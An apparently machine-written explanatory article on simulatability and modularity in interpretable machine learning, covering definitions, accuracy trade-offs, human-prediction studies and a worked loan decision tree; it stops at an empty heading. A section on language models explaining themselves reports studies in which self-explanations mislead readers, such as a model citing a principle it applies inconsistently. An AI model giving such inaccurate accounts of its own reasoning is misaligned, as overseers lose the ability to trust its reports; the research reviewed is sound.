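# Simulatability and modularity: when a person can follow a whole model, and when only its parts

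## Models, and two ways of making them understandable

Simulatability and modularity are two properties that help a person understand how a machine-learning model makes its predictions. A person can follow the whole of a simulatable model, but may be able to follow only the parts of a modular one. Both terms come from research on interpretable machine learning, which became more urgent as models came into use in medicine, criminal justice and finance.

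A model here means a trained procedure that takes the features of a case and returns a prediction. A feature is an input variable, such as a patient's age or blood pressure. The prediction can be a number, like a household's income, or a category, like "stroke" or "no stroke". A programmer chooses the model's general form, and a training algorithm fills in the details so that the predictions match the known outcomes of past cases as closely as the form allows. A model is judged mainly by how well it predicts cases that were not used in its training.

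### The forms a model can take

The simplest form is the linear model. It multiplies each feature x by a fixed weight w and adds the results to a constant b, so the prediction equals b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …. If the weight on years of schooling is 2,000, one more year adds 2,000 to the predicted income, whatever the other features are. For yes-or-no outcomes, logistic regression passes the same sum through a fixed curve that turns it into a probability.

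An additive model replaces each weighted feature with a function of that feature: b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …. The effect of age can then rise until sixty and fall afterwards, which a single weight cannot express. A generalized additive model, or GAM, may also pass the sum through a fixed curve, as logistic regression does, and some versions include a few functions of two features. Linear models are a special case of additive models, which are a special case of GAMs (*Interpretable Machine Learning*, 2021).

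A decision tree makes a prediction by applying a series of tests rather than by adding up terms. Each case starts with the test at the root, and each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds the prediction. The tests applied to a case form its path, and the depth of the tree is the number of tests on its longest path. In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025) fitted a small tree to the 2022 General Social Survey, an American dataset with 4,000 respondents and 15,000 variables. The tree predicts household income from variables such as the spouse's years of education and the respondent's self-assessed income class. It has four leaves, so four sentences can describe it completely. A rule list is a similar model, made up of if–then statements that the reader checks in order until one fits the case.

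A neural network passes the features through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it, and the last layer gives the prediction. Each step is easy arithmetic, but even a small network has thousands of weights, and a single weight rarely represents anything a person could name.

Trees can be just as hard to follow when there are enough of them. A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many trained trees. Liu and colleagues fitted one to the same income survey, with 500 trees of depth six. Each tree has up to 64 leaves, so a full description, with one sentence per leaf, can take up to 32,000 sentences.

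### Built to be understood, or explained afterwards

A designer can make a model understandable by restricting it in advance to a form that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree or a linear model with a few weights. Researchers call such models inherently interpretable, or glass-box models. Alternatively, the designer can train whichever model predicts best and then extract information from it without changing it. This information is called a post hoc explanation. The model being explained is usually a black box, meaning that it is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps it secret.

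Post hoc explanations take many forms. LIME, a widely used method, explains a single case by fitting a small linear model that imitates the black box near that case. A saliency map marks the regions of an image where a change would most affect the output. Other methods find the training cases most similar to the one being explained. These methods are attractive because they can interpret an opaque model without reducing its predictive performance, as Lipton (2016) acknowledges in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*.

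The drawback is that the explanation is separate from the model and can be wrong about it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that it must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the black box completely would equal it and make the original unnecessary. Even when the two agree in their outputs, the explanation can be wrong about how the model reaches them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. But age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model that uses race can reproduce the scores fairly well even if COMPAS does not use it. Rudin does not claim to know that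 COMPAS ignores race, only that ProPublica's model could not settle the matter.

One can measure this kind of error by applying a post hoc method to a glass-box model, where the right answer is known. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) does this using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings of the features are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. KernelSHAP, which uses sampling to divide a prediction among the features, reached 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. LIME stayed at about 0.63 regardless of the number of samples. The paper reports that LIME misidentified roughly half of the ten most important features, though its Jaccard index of 0.45, a measure of overlap, implies that LIME misidentified about four. Either figure is a poor result on a model that anyone could have read directly, but it comes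 from a single application.

I would be a mistake to conclude that post hoc explanations are worthless.

 

Lipton notes that a diagnosis model can help a doctor by pointing to similar past cases, even if this does not show how the model works. A readable model does not guarantee a concise explanation. *No silver bullet* argues that the reasons people read off an interpretable model by hand, while correct, can include any number of features that were unnecessary for the prediction.

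### Where the two terms come from

Lipton was reacting to loose usage. Papers kept asserting that linear models were interpretable and neural networks were not, mostly without a definition, and he concluded that the word covered several distinct ideas. He set post hoc explanation on one side and transparency, meaning an understanding of the mechanism by which the model works, on the other. Transparency he then divided by the level at which the understanding applies:

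- simulatability, at the level of the entire model
- decomposability, at the level of the individual inputs, parameters and calculations
- algorithmic transparency, at the level of the training algorithm, where one might for example prove that training will converge to a unique solution

This division casts doubt on the usual ranking of models by interpretability. A linear model is not simulatable when it has very many features, and not decomposable when its features are heavily engineered, even though its training algorithm is well understood.

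Researchers still sort models this way. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and assigned each method to one of Lipton's categories. They classed decision trees and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, as simulatable, and linear models and GAMs as decomposable. However, they use "algorithmic transparency" to mean that the mathematics from input to output is open to scrutiny, whereas Lipton used it to refer to the behaviour of the training procedure. It is therefore worth checking which sense a paper uses when it applies these labels.

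In *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) kept Lipton's term simulatability but replaced his decomposability with modularity, a looser requirement. Simulatability and modularity are two of their five ways of building a model that people can understand. A third is sparsity, which limits the number of nonzero parameters, and the other two involve constructing more meaningful features. The categories overlap in practice, since a sparse model is small and therefore easier to simulate.

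### Accuracy about the world and accuracy about the model

Murdoch and colleagues also proposed three standards for judging an interpretation. Predictive accuracy is how well the model captures the relationships in the data. Researchers estimate it on test cases, which have to resemble the population of interest, because patients from one hospital may be a poor guide to patients elsewhere. Descriptive accuracy is how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned. Relevancy is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into the problem. In genomics, a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want something different from the same model.

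Simulatable models do very well on descriptive accuracy because the reader works through the model itself, not an approximation that could misrepresent it. But descriptive accuracy only measures fidelity to the model. Murdoch and colleagues describe a rule list that predicts whether a patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, will have a stroke within a year. Trained on 12,586 patients, it reaches competitive accuracy with only seven if–then statements. Yet rules of this kind can change significantly when someone retrains the model, so a reader can understand the list perfectly and still learn little reliable information about strokes.

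Simulatable models can predict less accurately than larger ones. A person can follow a whole model only if it is small, and a small model must leave something out if the outcome depends on many features in combination. Liu and colleagues compared two models on the income survey by R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model accounts for, using data held back from training. The four-leaf tree scored 0.28 and the ensemble of 500 trees scored 0.55.

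Researchers disagree about how often the loss is this large. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* trade off, at least for structured data with meaningful features. When she worked on predicting electrical grid failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. She also reports that a list of three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Older evidence supports her view. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by Hand in which simple models often achieved over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones across a standard collection of datasets. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical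 tasks, in which opaque ensembles were more accurate but choosing an interpretable model led to only a limited loss of accuracy.

The income survey fits Rudin's view better than the two scores suggest. The ten rules that Liu and colleagues later extracted from their ensemble reached an R² of 0.50, so much of the tree's deficit came from the particular small model they had started with rather than from its small size. Ten weighted rules are harder to follow than one path through a tree, though, since several may apply at once and the reader has to add them up. Billa and colleagues found something similar on tasks with a numerical outcome. Decision trees, which they capped at a depth of six to keep them simulatable, ranked in the bottom tier, while symbolic regression, which they also count as simulatable, was statistically indistinguishable from the best method, a type of GAM. Their study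 included no black boxes, so it doesn't show how much accuracy any of these methods loses compared with one.

The loss seems real on some problems and negligible on many others, so one has to measure it case by case. Murdoch and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a model that is built to be understood, predicts reasonably well and suits its audience over a complex model with a post hoc explanation.

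Simulatability is more demanding than modularity because the intended reader must be able to reason through the model's entire decision process for any input. Modularity requires only that the reader can interpret a meaningful part of that process independently of the rest.

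## What it means to reason through an entire decision process

Lipton describes simulatability in two ways. A person should be able to "contemplate the entire model at once", and should also be able to take a case and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in a reasonable time. The first requires holding the whole model in mind, while the second requires keeping track of only the current calculation and the result so far.

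Murdoch and colleagues call a model simulatable only if its intended reader can internally simulate its whole decision process and reason through it for any input. They call this a very strong constraint, which a model can generally meet only if it has few features and the underlying relationship is simple.

### What the definitions leave open

Neither definition is precise enough to settle whether a given model is simulatable. Anyone applying them must first decide who the reader is, how much time the reader has, whether the reader can use paper or a calculator, which inputs count, and how many mistakes are acceptable.

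The choice of reader matters because expertise changes how much a person can take in. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest that experience affects the "cognitive chunks" into which people organise information. A cardiologist might recognise three tests on an electrocardiogram as one familiar pattern, while a patient would have to work through each one separately. Doshi-Velez and Kim also point out that the time available depends on the task, since a bedside decision has to be quick but a scientist may spend hours on a model.

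Lipton doesn't mention aids, but Murdoch and colleagues' word "internally" seems to rule out pen and paper. On that reading, a linear model with five weights such as 0.37 is already too much for most people, who cannot multiply and add five decimals in their heads. With a calculator, they could manage fifty weights.

An "arbitrary" input can be a rare one, so a reader must be able to follow unusual cases as well as typical ones. Experiments can only test a sample of inputs, and a reader who does well on the sample may still fail on unusual cases, which are often the ones an auditor cares about.

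The two definitions also don't specify an acceptable error rate, even though small errors accumulate quickly. Suppose a reader gets each step right 99% of the time, mistakes are independent, and any mistake makes the result wrong. The reader will then be right about 82% of the time after 20 steps and 37% of the time after 100.

Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human cognition is so limited that the ambiguity might span only several orders of magnitude. Even three orders of magnitude is a wide range, from ten calculations to ten thousand, and it includes many of the models people disagree about. But human limits do exclude the largest models. At one calculation per second, a person would need more than thirty years to work through a network that used each of its billion weights once.

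A statement like "decision trees are simulatable" is therefore incomplete without the size of the tree and the conditions for the reader. Lipton accepts this and suggests that a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

### The size of a model and the work of one prediction

Even with the reader and the conditions fixed, one can measure a model's complexity by its total size or by the work needed for one prediction. Lipton noticed that the two measures can differ greatly in a decision tree and suggested that simulatability might have two subtypes, one for each.

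The size of a decision tree differs from the number of steps in a prediction because each test sends the case down one branch, and the reader can ignore the other. If every path in a tree has d tests, the tree has 2ᵈ leaves. Adding one more test to every path doubles the number of leaves but adds only one step to each prediction. In a linear model, every weight contributes to every prediction, so the reader can't ignore any of them.

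| Model | Total size | Work for one prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model with 50 features | 50 weights and a constant | 50 multiplications and 50 additions |
| List of 50 rules | 50 rules | 1 to 50 rules |
| Full tree of depth 6 | 63 tests, 64 leaves | 6 tests |
| Full tree of depth 20 | 1,048,575 tests, 1,048,576 leaves | 20 tests |
| 500 full trees of depth 6 | 31,500 tests, 32,000 leaves | 3,000 tests, then combining 500 outputs |

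Some models instead need far more calculations for one prediction than they have weights. Convolutional networks, for example, process images by applying the same small set of weights at many positions in the picture.

The relevant measure depends on what the reader wants to know. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish local interpretability, knowing the reasons for a specific decision, from global interpretability, knowing the general patterns. A rejected loan applicant needs to check only one path through a deep tree, while an inspector who suspects the lender of discrimination has to know about all the paths. Murdoch and colleagues measure the whole model, as the inspector would need to. They count the nodes in a tree and the rules in a rule list, and say that both kinds of model stop being simulatable when they become large.

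### Surveying, executing and predicting

The word "simulatable" now covers three abilities:

- surveying the model, which means knowing how it behaves across all its inputs
- executing the model, which means working through its steps for one input
- predicting its output for an input, by any means

Someone who can survey a four-leaf tree can also execute it and predict its output. The same person can execute a tree of depth 20 on any case but cannot survey it. A loan officer who has watched a black box make thousands of decisions may predict the next one fairly well without knowing anything about how it calculates them.

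Experiments mostly measure how well people predict a model's behavior, because predictions are easy to score. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two such tasks. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and must give the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and must say what change to the input would produce a different output.

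Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, define a model as simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. They take this ability as a sign that the person understands why the model produces its outputs. Their definition leaves out the calculations, which were central to Lipton's.

### How people can succeed without knowing the model

A person can easily pass a prediction test without following the model's reasoning. If a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative and is usually right, a person can judge each review and assume that the model will give the same answer. Hase and Bansal's review classifier was right about 81% of the time on ordinary test data, so someone who judged every review correctly would have predicted about 81% of its outputs without knowing anything about the classifier.

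An explanation can also reveal the model's output. LIME, for example, reports a predicted probability along with its weights, so anyone who sees that number can read off the likely output. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that tested people on the same cases the explanations described.

They kept the explained cases separate from the test cases and compared performance with a baseline without explanations. They also included equal numbers of correct and incorrect model outputs for each class, so that participants who simply judged every review correctly would predict the model's output only 50% of the time. They made participants answer every item, because a method that explains only a few cases looks better than it is if people can skip the rest.

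The participants were 32 undergraduates with some background in computer science or statistics. Some predicted the outputs of a network that classified film reviews, while others predicted the outputs of a network that used census data to classify whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs on new cases, then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs on the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case, the model's output and an edited version of the case, and predicted the output for the edited version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's task, by contrast, people have to come up with the change themselves.

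Before seeing any explanation, the students were right about 70% of the time in the forward test and 63% in the counterfactual test, where guessing would have given 50%. They could predict the models better than chance even though they had never seen either network's weights and could neither survey nor execute the models.

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses covering five explanation methods and found only two statistically significant improvements in accuracy. LIME raised accuracy on the census data by 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9. Their prototype method, which shows the most similar of a set of learned examples, raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points, with a similar margin. A composite of several methods produced no significant improvement. The two significant results are weak evidence, because the paper's two main tables contain twenty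 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one significant result at the usual 5% threshold. The wide margins also mean that some of the other methods may help by an amount the study was too small to detect.

One item shows how an explanation can fail. An edit to a favourable review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed other words, and the classifier's output became negative. The Anchor method, which looks for a rule sufficient for an output, had produced a rule based on the presence of "bittersweet" for the original prediction. The rule no longer applied once that word was gone, so it gave no indication of the new output.

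The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the model had reached its output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students were more likely to predict the model's output correctly when they rated an explanation higher. So asking people whether they understand a model is a poor substitute for testing whether they can predict its output.

### Language models that explain themselves

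Recent research applies the same test to language models. These can contain hundreds of billions of weights or more, so nobody can survey or execute one by hand. But a language model can produce an explanation of its own answer, and researchers can score that explanation by whether it helps a reader predict the model's other answers.

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" when asked whether dolphins swim, and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would then expect the model to say that starfish swim too. If it says they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about how the model answers, even though the original answer was correct.

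The largest of the recent studies is fairly encouraging. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, most of them descriptions of patients, employees or bank customers that differed in at most two features. The readers were five other language models. They predicted the answer to the second case, once with and once without the explanation of the first answer. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

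(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The models scored between 11% and 37%. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. It swerved when the sexes were reversed.

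People seem to benefit much less. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about fifteen more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Explanations could do harm if they make people much more confident but barely more accurate.

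In the same study, explanations raised a weaker language-model reader's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15. These gains are not strictly comparable with the human result, because the language models apparently did not have to guess. The language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time on the items both answered, so it is risky to treat results from language-model readers, including those of Mayne and colleagues, as evidence about people.

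The gains also depend on how researchers create the test questions. Hong and Roth's participants improved by six points on follow-up questions that added background facts, and got slightly worse on those written by GPT-3.5.

Some of the benefit of explanations comes from helping the reader with the task itself, which Hase and Bansal tried to exclude. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used a language model as the reader and had it predict other models' answers to questions about short passages. Explanations written after the answer raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 3 to 4.5 points, while chain-of-thought reasoning, written before the answer, raised it by 18 to 24. When the reader used Llama's reasoning to predict the answers of other models, accuracy still rose by 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 for Llama's own answers. About three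 quarters of the benefit was therefore not specific to Llama, probably because the reasoning helped the reader understand the passage.

Mayne and colleagues ran a similar check by replacing each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. Scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers interpret this drop as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. They may be right, but the drop is roughly a tenth of the total benefit.

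*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) starts from unexpected behaviour in realistic conversations. One model, Gemma, misstated the range of a function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 responses. When an automated investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in one of 30. A language-model reader then had to judge, from the original conversation, whether such an edit would change the behaviour. The reader also had three tools that describe a model's internal activity, but none improved its predictions. The tools often picked up both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them.

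Karvonen and colleagues did not let the reader run the edited prompt, since this would have revealed the answer. A definition of simulatability needs a similar limit on how a person may predict the model's output. Without one, anyone with a computer could meet the definition by running a copy of the model, which is the most reliable way to predict it but requires no understanding.

Language models are also hard to simulate because the same input can produce different outputs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that researchers should not treat a single run as definitive evidence about an explanation. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a reader who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would score 77.8%. The explanations achieved 35.6%, so randomness accounts for some of the failures but not most of them. Karvonen and colleagues avoid the problem by asking about rates, and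 count an edit as changing a behaviour if it shifts the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points. For longer texts, we can expect a reader to predict at most which content will appear, not the exact wording.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a model with 20 yes-or-no features is a table that lists a prediction for each of the 1,048,576 possible combinations. If the rows are in order, a reader can find any row in about 20 comparisons by repeatedly halving the part of the table left to search. The reader can therefore work out the model's prediction for any input within minutes, but cannot take in the whole table.

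Murdoch and colleagues insist that a reader be able to *reason* about a simulatable model's decision process as well as execute it. This seems right, because if execution were enough, every model with 20 yes-or-no features would be simulatable. One could run even the most opaque neural network on every combination of features and give the reader a table of the results. Each row would contain a prediction but no reason for it, and a reader would learn nothing about the next row from reading one.

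Whether a reader can survey the model depends on the length of the shortest complete description that the reader has and can use, not on the number of rows in the table. If a table with a million rows contains "yes" in exactly those rows where the patient is over sixty, a reader who knows this can replace the table with one sentence and survey the model at once.

A nearest-neighbour model stores its training cases and gives each new case the outcome of the most similar stored one. The procedure is easy to state, but the work of carrying it out grows with the number of stored cases. With 20 stored patients and ten features, a reader has to compare 200 pairs of values, which is feasible on paper. With 10,000 patients there are 100,000 pairs, which would take more than a day at one per second. If software finds the nearest case, the reader can see where the prediction came from but has to trust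 that no other case was closer.

Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023), in *Proto-lm*, built a more elaborate model of this kind for text. It compares each text with hundreds of learned prototypes, which the reader sees as training examples, and bases its prediction on the similarities. They tested its simulatability by showing crowd workers the five closest prototypes for each text, and the workers reproduced 90% of the model's outputs on film reviews and 92% on a question-answering task. However, the workers saw explanations for the same cases they had to predict. The model also classified about 97% of the reviews correctly, so someone who simply judged the reviews well would have matched its outputs more often than the workers did. More importantly, the workers could not have calculated the outputs themselves, because a language model computes the similarities. Xie and colleagues acknowledge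 that this reliance on a language model limits how far anyone can interpret the system.

**A tiny neural network on a worksheet.** Take a network with two yes-or-no features, x₁ and x₂, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. It has two hidden units, each of which replaces a negative result with zero:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- prediction = h₁ − 2h₂

If both features are 1, then h₁ is 2, h₂ is 1 and the prediction is 0. If only one feature is 1, then h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and the prediction is 1. If both features are 0, the prediction is 0. Anyone who can add and subtract can fill in a worksheet with these three lines. Slack and colleagues later had people do this kind of exercise in an experiment. The network meets Lipton's requirement that a person can step through every calculation, even though people usually call this class of models black boxes.

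A person could complete the worksheet correctly every time without noticing that the network predicts 1 when exactly one of the features is present. That person has executed the model without surveying it, which leaves open whether they understand it. This network is easy to survey because it has only four possible inputs, and the pattern is obvious once they are side by side. With ten features and two hidden layers of ten units, one prediction takes 210 multiplications. A determined reader with a calculator could still finish the worksheet, but surveying the network would mean comparing 1,024 combinations of yes-or-no features, and there might be no short sentence that describes the result.

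## Why a small decision tree is the standard example

A person can work through a small decision tree without doing any arithmetic, and can also take in the whole tree at once. Researchers therefore often use trees as their example of a simulatable model, as Murdoch and colleagues note. The invented tree below is small enough to check by hand.

Suppose a lender has records of 100 applicants who received a loan, 40 of whom defaulted. A learning algorithm uses these records to build a tree that predicts whether a new applicant will default. The root tests whether the applicant has ever missed a payment. For applicants who have, the next test is whether they have savings over 5,000. For those who haven't, it is whether their debt is over 40% of their income. Each leaf predicts the more common outcome among the past applicants who reached it.

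| Missed a payment? | Next test | Applicants | Defaults | Prediction | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Savings over 5,000: yes | 8 | 3 | Repay | 3 |
| Yes | Savings over 5,000: no | 22 | 21 | Default | 1 |
| No | Debt over 40% of income: yes | 20 | 11 | Default | 9 |
| No | Debt over 40% of income: no | 50 | 5 | Repay | 5 |

The tree is wrong about 18 of the 100 applicants. A lender who predicted repayment for everyone would be wrong about 40.

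### How an algorithm grows the tree

The algorithm starts with all 100 applicants in one group and looks for the test that best separates those who defaulted from those who repaid. A common way to score a test is Gini impurity, which measures how mixed a group is. If a share p of the group defaulted, its impurity is

1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

A group's Gini impurity is the probability that two records drawn at random from it have different outcomes, if the first record is put back before the second draw. It is 0 when everyone in the group has the same outcome and 0.5 when the group is evenly split between two outcomes.

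For all 100 applicants, the impurity is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. The question about missed payments divides them into a group of 30 with 24 defaults and a group of 70 with 16:

- missed a payment: 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32
- never missed a payment: 2 × 0.229 × 0.771 = 0.353

The algorithm weights each figure by the size of its group, which gives 0.3 × 0.32 + 0.7 × 0.353 = 0.343. It does the same for every other candidate test and keeps the one with the lowest result.

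| Candidate for the root | Applicants answering yes | Applicants answering no | Weighted impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment | 30, with 24 defaults | 70, with 16 defaults | 0.343 |
| Debt over 40% of income | 36, with 25 defaults | 64, with 15 defaults | 0.382 |
| Savings over 5,000 | 48, with 10 defaults | 52, with 30 defaults | 0.412 |

For a numerical feature like savings, it also tries other cut-offs, such as 4,000 or 6,000.

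The algorithm then splits each of the two groups separately. Among applicants who missed a payment, the savings test lowers the impurity from 0.32 to 0.189. Among the rest, the debt test lowers it from 0.353 to 0.27. The tree stops growing when it reaches a depth the designer set, or when the groups become too small to divide.

Counting errors would be a simpler way to choose tests, but it would miss some useful ones. If the algorithm used savings to divide the 70 applicants who never missed a payment, it would get a group of 40 with 7 defaults and a group of 30 with 9. The tree would predict repayment for both groups, so the number of errors would stay at 16. The impurity would still fall slightly, to 0.345, because the first group has a lower default rate than the second. A later test might build on that difference.

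This procedure is greedy, meaning it picks the best test at each step without looking ahead or revising earlier choices. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, warn that a bad choice near the top can make a tree both less accurate and harder to interpret. They tested two standard greedy algorithms, CART and C5.0, on identifying whether X had won in finished games of tic-tac-toe. A tree can do this perfectly, but CART's trees were right only 90% of the time and C5.0's 94%.

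*Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2023) limits the depth of the tree and uses mathematical optimisation to find the one that best fits the training data, because an exhaustive search over all possible trees is impractical. A better search can improve accuracy without making the tree harder to follow, since the work of following a tree does not depend on how an algorithm found it.

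### Putting questions to the tree

Suppose a new applicant is 34 years old and rents a flat. She has never missed a payment, has 2,000 in savings and owes 45% of her income. She answers "no" at the root and "yes" to the debt question, so the reader reaches the tree's prediction of default after two comparisons. The table also shows that this prediction is shaky, since only 11 of the 20 past applicants at that leaf defaulted.

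Counterfactual questions are just as quick to answer. If she reduced her debt to 35% of her income, she would reach the neighbouring leaf and the prediction would change to repayment. If she raised her savings to 10,000 instead, the prediction would stay the same, because her path doesn't include the savings test.

She might also ask why the tree did not predict that she would repay. *No silver bullet* treats this as a search for sets of features that would change the prediction if their values changed, with no unnecessary features. To find them, the reader looks at each leaf that predicts repayment and notes which answers on its path differ from hers. One leaf requires only a lower debt. The other requires both a missed payment and savings over 5,000, and neither change would be enough alone.

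The second answer is useless as advice, but it shows that for an applicant with high debt and high savings, missing a payment changes the tree's prediction from default to repayment. An auditor would want to know whether this odd pattern reflects anything real, especially since the leaf responsible contains only eight people.

Her path through the tree also gives a reason for the original prediction: she has never missed a payment and her debt is high. This reason is correct, because anyone with those two answers gets the same prediction. But her path doesn't show that high debt and low savings are also a correct reason, since they are enough for a prediction of default whether or not the applicant has missed a payment. A longer path may also contain unnecessary tests. *No silver bullet* gives an example from a tic-tac-toe tree, where one case goes through five tests although two of the features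 are enough to determine the prediction. According to the paper, most people are unlikely to notice this by looking at the tree.

To answer a question about the whole model, such as when savings matter, the reader finds every place where the tree tests savings. This tree tests them only once, below "yes" at the root. Savings therefore matter only for applicants who have missed a payment, and debt matters only for those who haven't. This is an interaction, meaning the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

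The answer describes how the tree works, which may differ from how borrowers behave. Among past applicants who never missed a payment, 30% of those with low savings defaulted, compared with 17.5% of those with high savings. Savings were related to default in this group too, but the tree doesn't use savings there because debt better separated those who defaulted from those who didn't.

### What makes these questions easy

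Each step compares one value with one cut-off. The reader has to remember only the current position in the tree, not any numbers from earlier steps, and can ignore features the tree doesn't use, like the applicant's age. All four outcomes are also visible at once, so the reader can start from an outcome and work back to the cases that lead to it.

Jo and colleagues count shallow trees among the most simulatable models for similar reasons. To compare different kinds of model, they propose a measure called decision complexity, the minimum number of parameters a model needs to make a prediction for a new case. The loan tree scores 7, for its three tests and four leaves. A nearest-neighbour model that stores all the lender's records scores 100.

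A logistic regression on the same three features would have a decision complexity of only 4 (three weights and a constant), although most people would find it harder to work through than the tree. Decision complexity counts looking up an answer and multiplying by 0.37 as equal steps. It also counts all seven nodes of the tree, though a prediction for any one applicant uses only two tests and a leaf. It therefore measures the size of a model more than the work of making one prediction.

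### The same predictions as a list or a set

Letham and colleagues point out that any decision tree can be rewritten as a rule list. The loan tree becomes:

1. If the applicant has missed a payment and has savings over 5,000, predict repayment.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant has missed a payment, predict default.
3. Otherwise, if debt is over 40% of income, predict default.
4. Otherwise, predict repayment.

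The 34-year-old applicant gets her prediction from line 3. The list is about as easy to follow as the tree, but it is harder to say what a single line means. Line 3 applies to people with high debt only if they have never missed a payment, because lines 1 and 2 already cover everyone who has. Someone who read only line 3 would think it applied to everyone with high debt.

These hidden conditions accumulate as a list gets longer. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) gives the example of a list for medical diagnosis whose third rule predicts diabetes for patients aged 60 or over with a body mass index above a cut-off. The rule applies only to those who also aren't at risk of depression and who don't both smoke and have a respiratory illness.

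The hidden conditions also make "why not" questions harder. Changing a list's prediction requires a case that fits a line with a different outcome and none of the lines above it. *No silver bullet* proves that even deciding whether such a case exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on all long lists. For a decision tree, a computer can find all the answers to a "why not" question in time that grows only moderately with the tree's size. The difference arises because one line of a list can combine several features, while a test in an ordinary tree uses only one. A person can answer either kind of question about a list with four short lines.

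An unordered rule set removes the dependence between lines. The loan tree needs only two rules, with repayment as the prediction for everyone else:

- If the applicant has missed a payment and has savings of 5,000 or less, predict default.
- If the applicant has never missed a payment and has debt over 40% of income, predict default.

Each rule is true on its own, so a reader can understand or criticise one without looking at the others. Lakkaraju and colleagues designed their method to learn sets of such rules, and found that people understood these sets better than lists.

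Applying a rule set can take more work than applying a rule list, though, because the reader can't always stop at the first match. They may have to check every rule in case another one applies and gives a different prediction. The two loan rules can never both apply, because they come from separate branches of a tree. Rules that an algorithm learns directly may overlap or leave some cases uncovered. An overlap is harmless when the rules agree, as in a small example in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021), where either of two features is enough for a positive prediction. When the rules disagree, the model must include a way to choose between them.

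Lakkaraju and colleagues use a default prediction for cases that no rule covers and a tie-breaker for cases that several rules cover. Across their datasets, 14% to 22% of cases needed one or the other. The tie-breaker picks the rule with the highest F1 score on the training data. This score combines how often a rule is right when it applies with how many of the relevant cases it identifies, and a reader can't work it out from the text of the rules.

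*Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification* (2022) argues that most methods claiming to learn unordered rules bring back an order in this way. If rules are ranked, a reader must check all the higher-ranked rules before relying on a lower one, as with a rule list. A rule set is easier to understand than a rule list only to the extent that its rules don't conflict.

### Points scores

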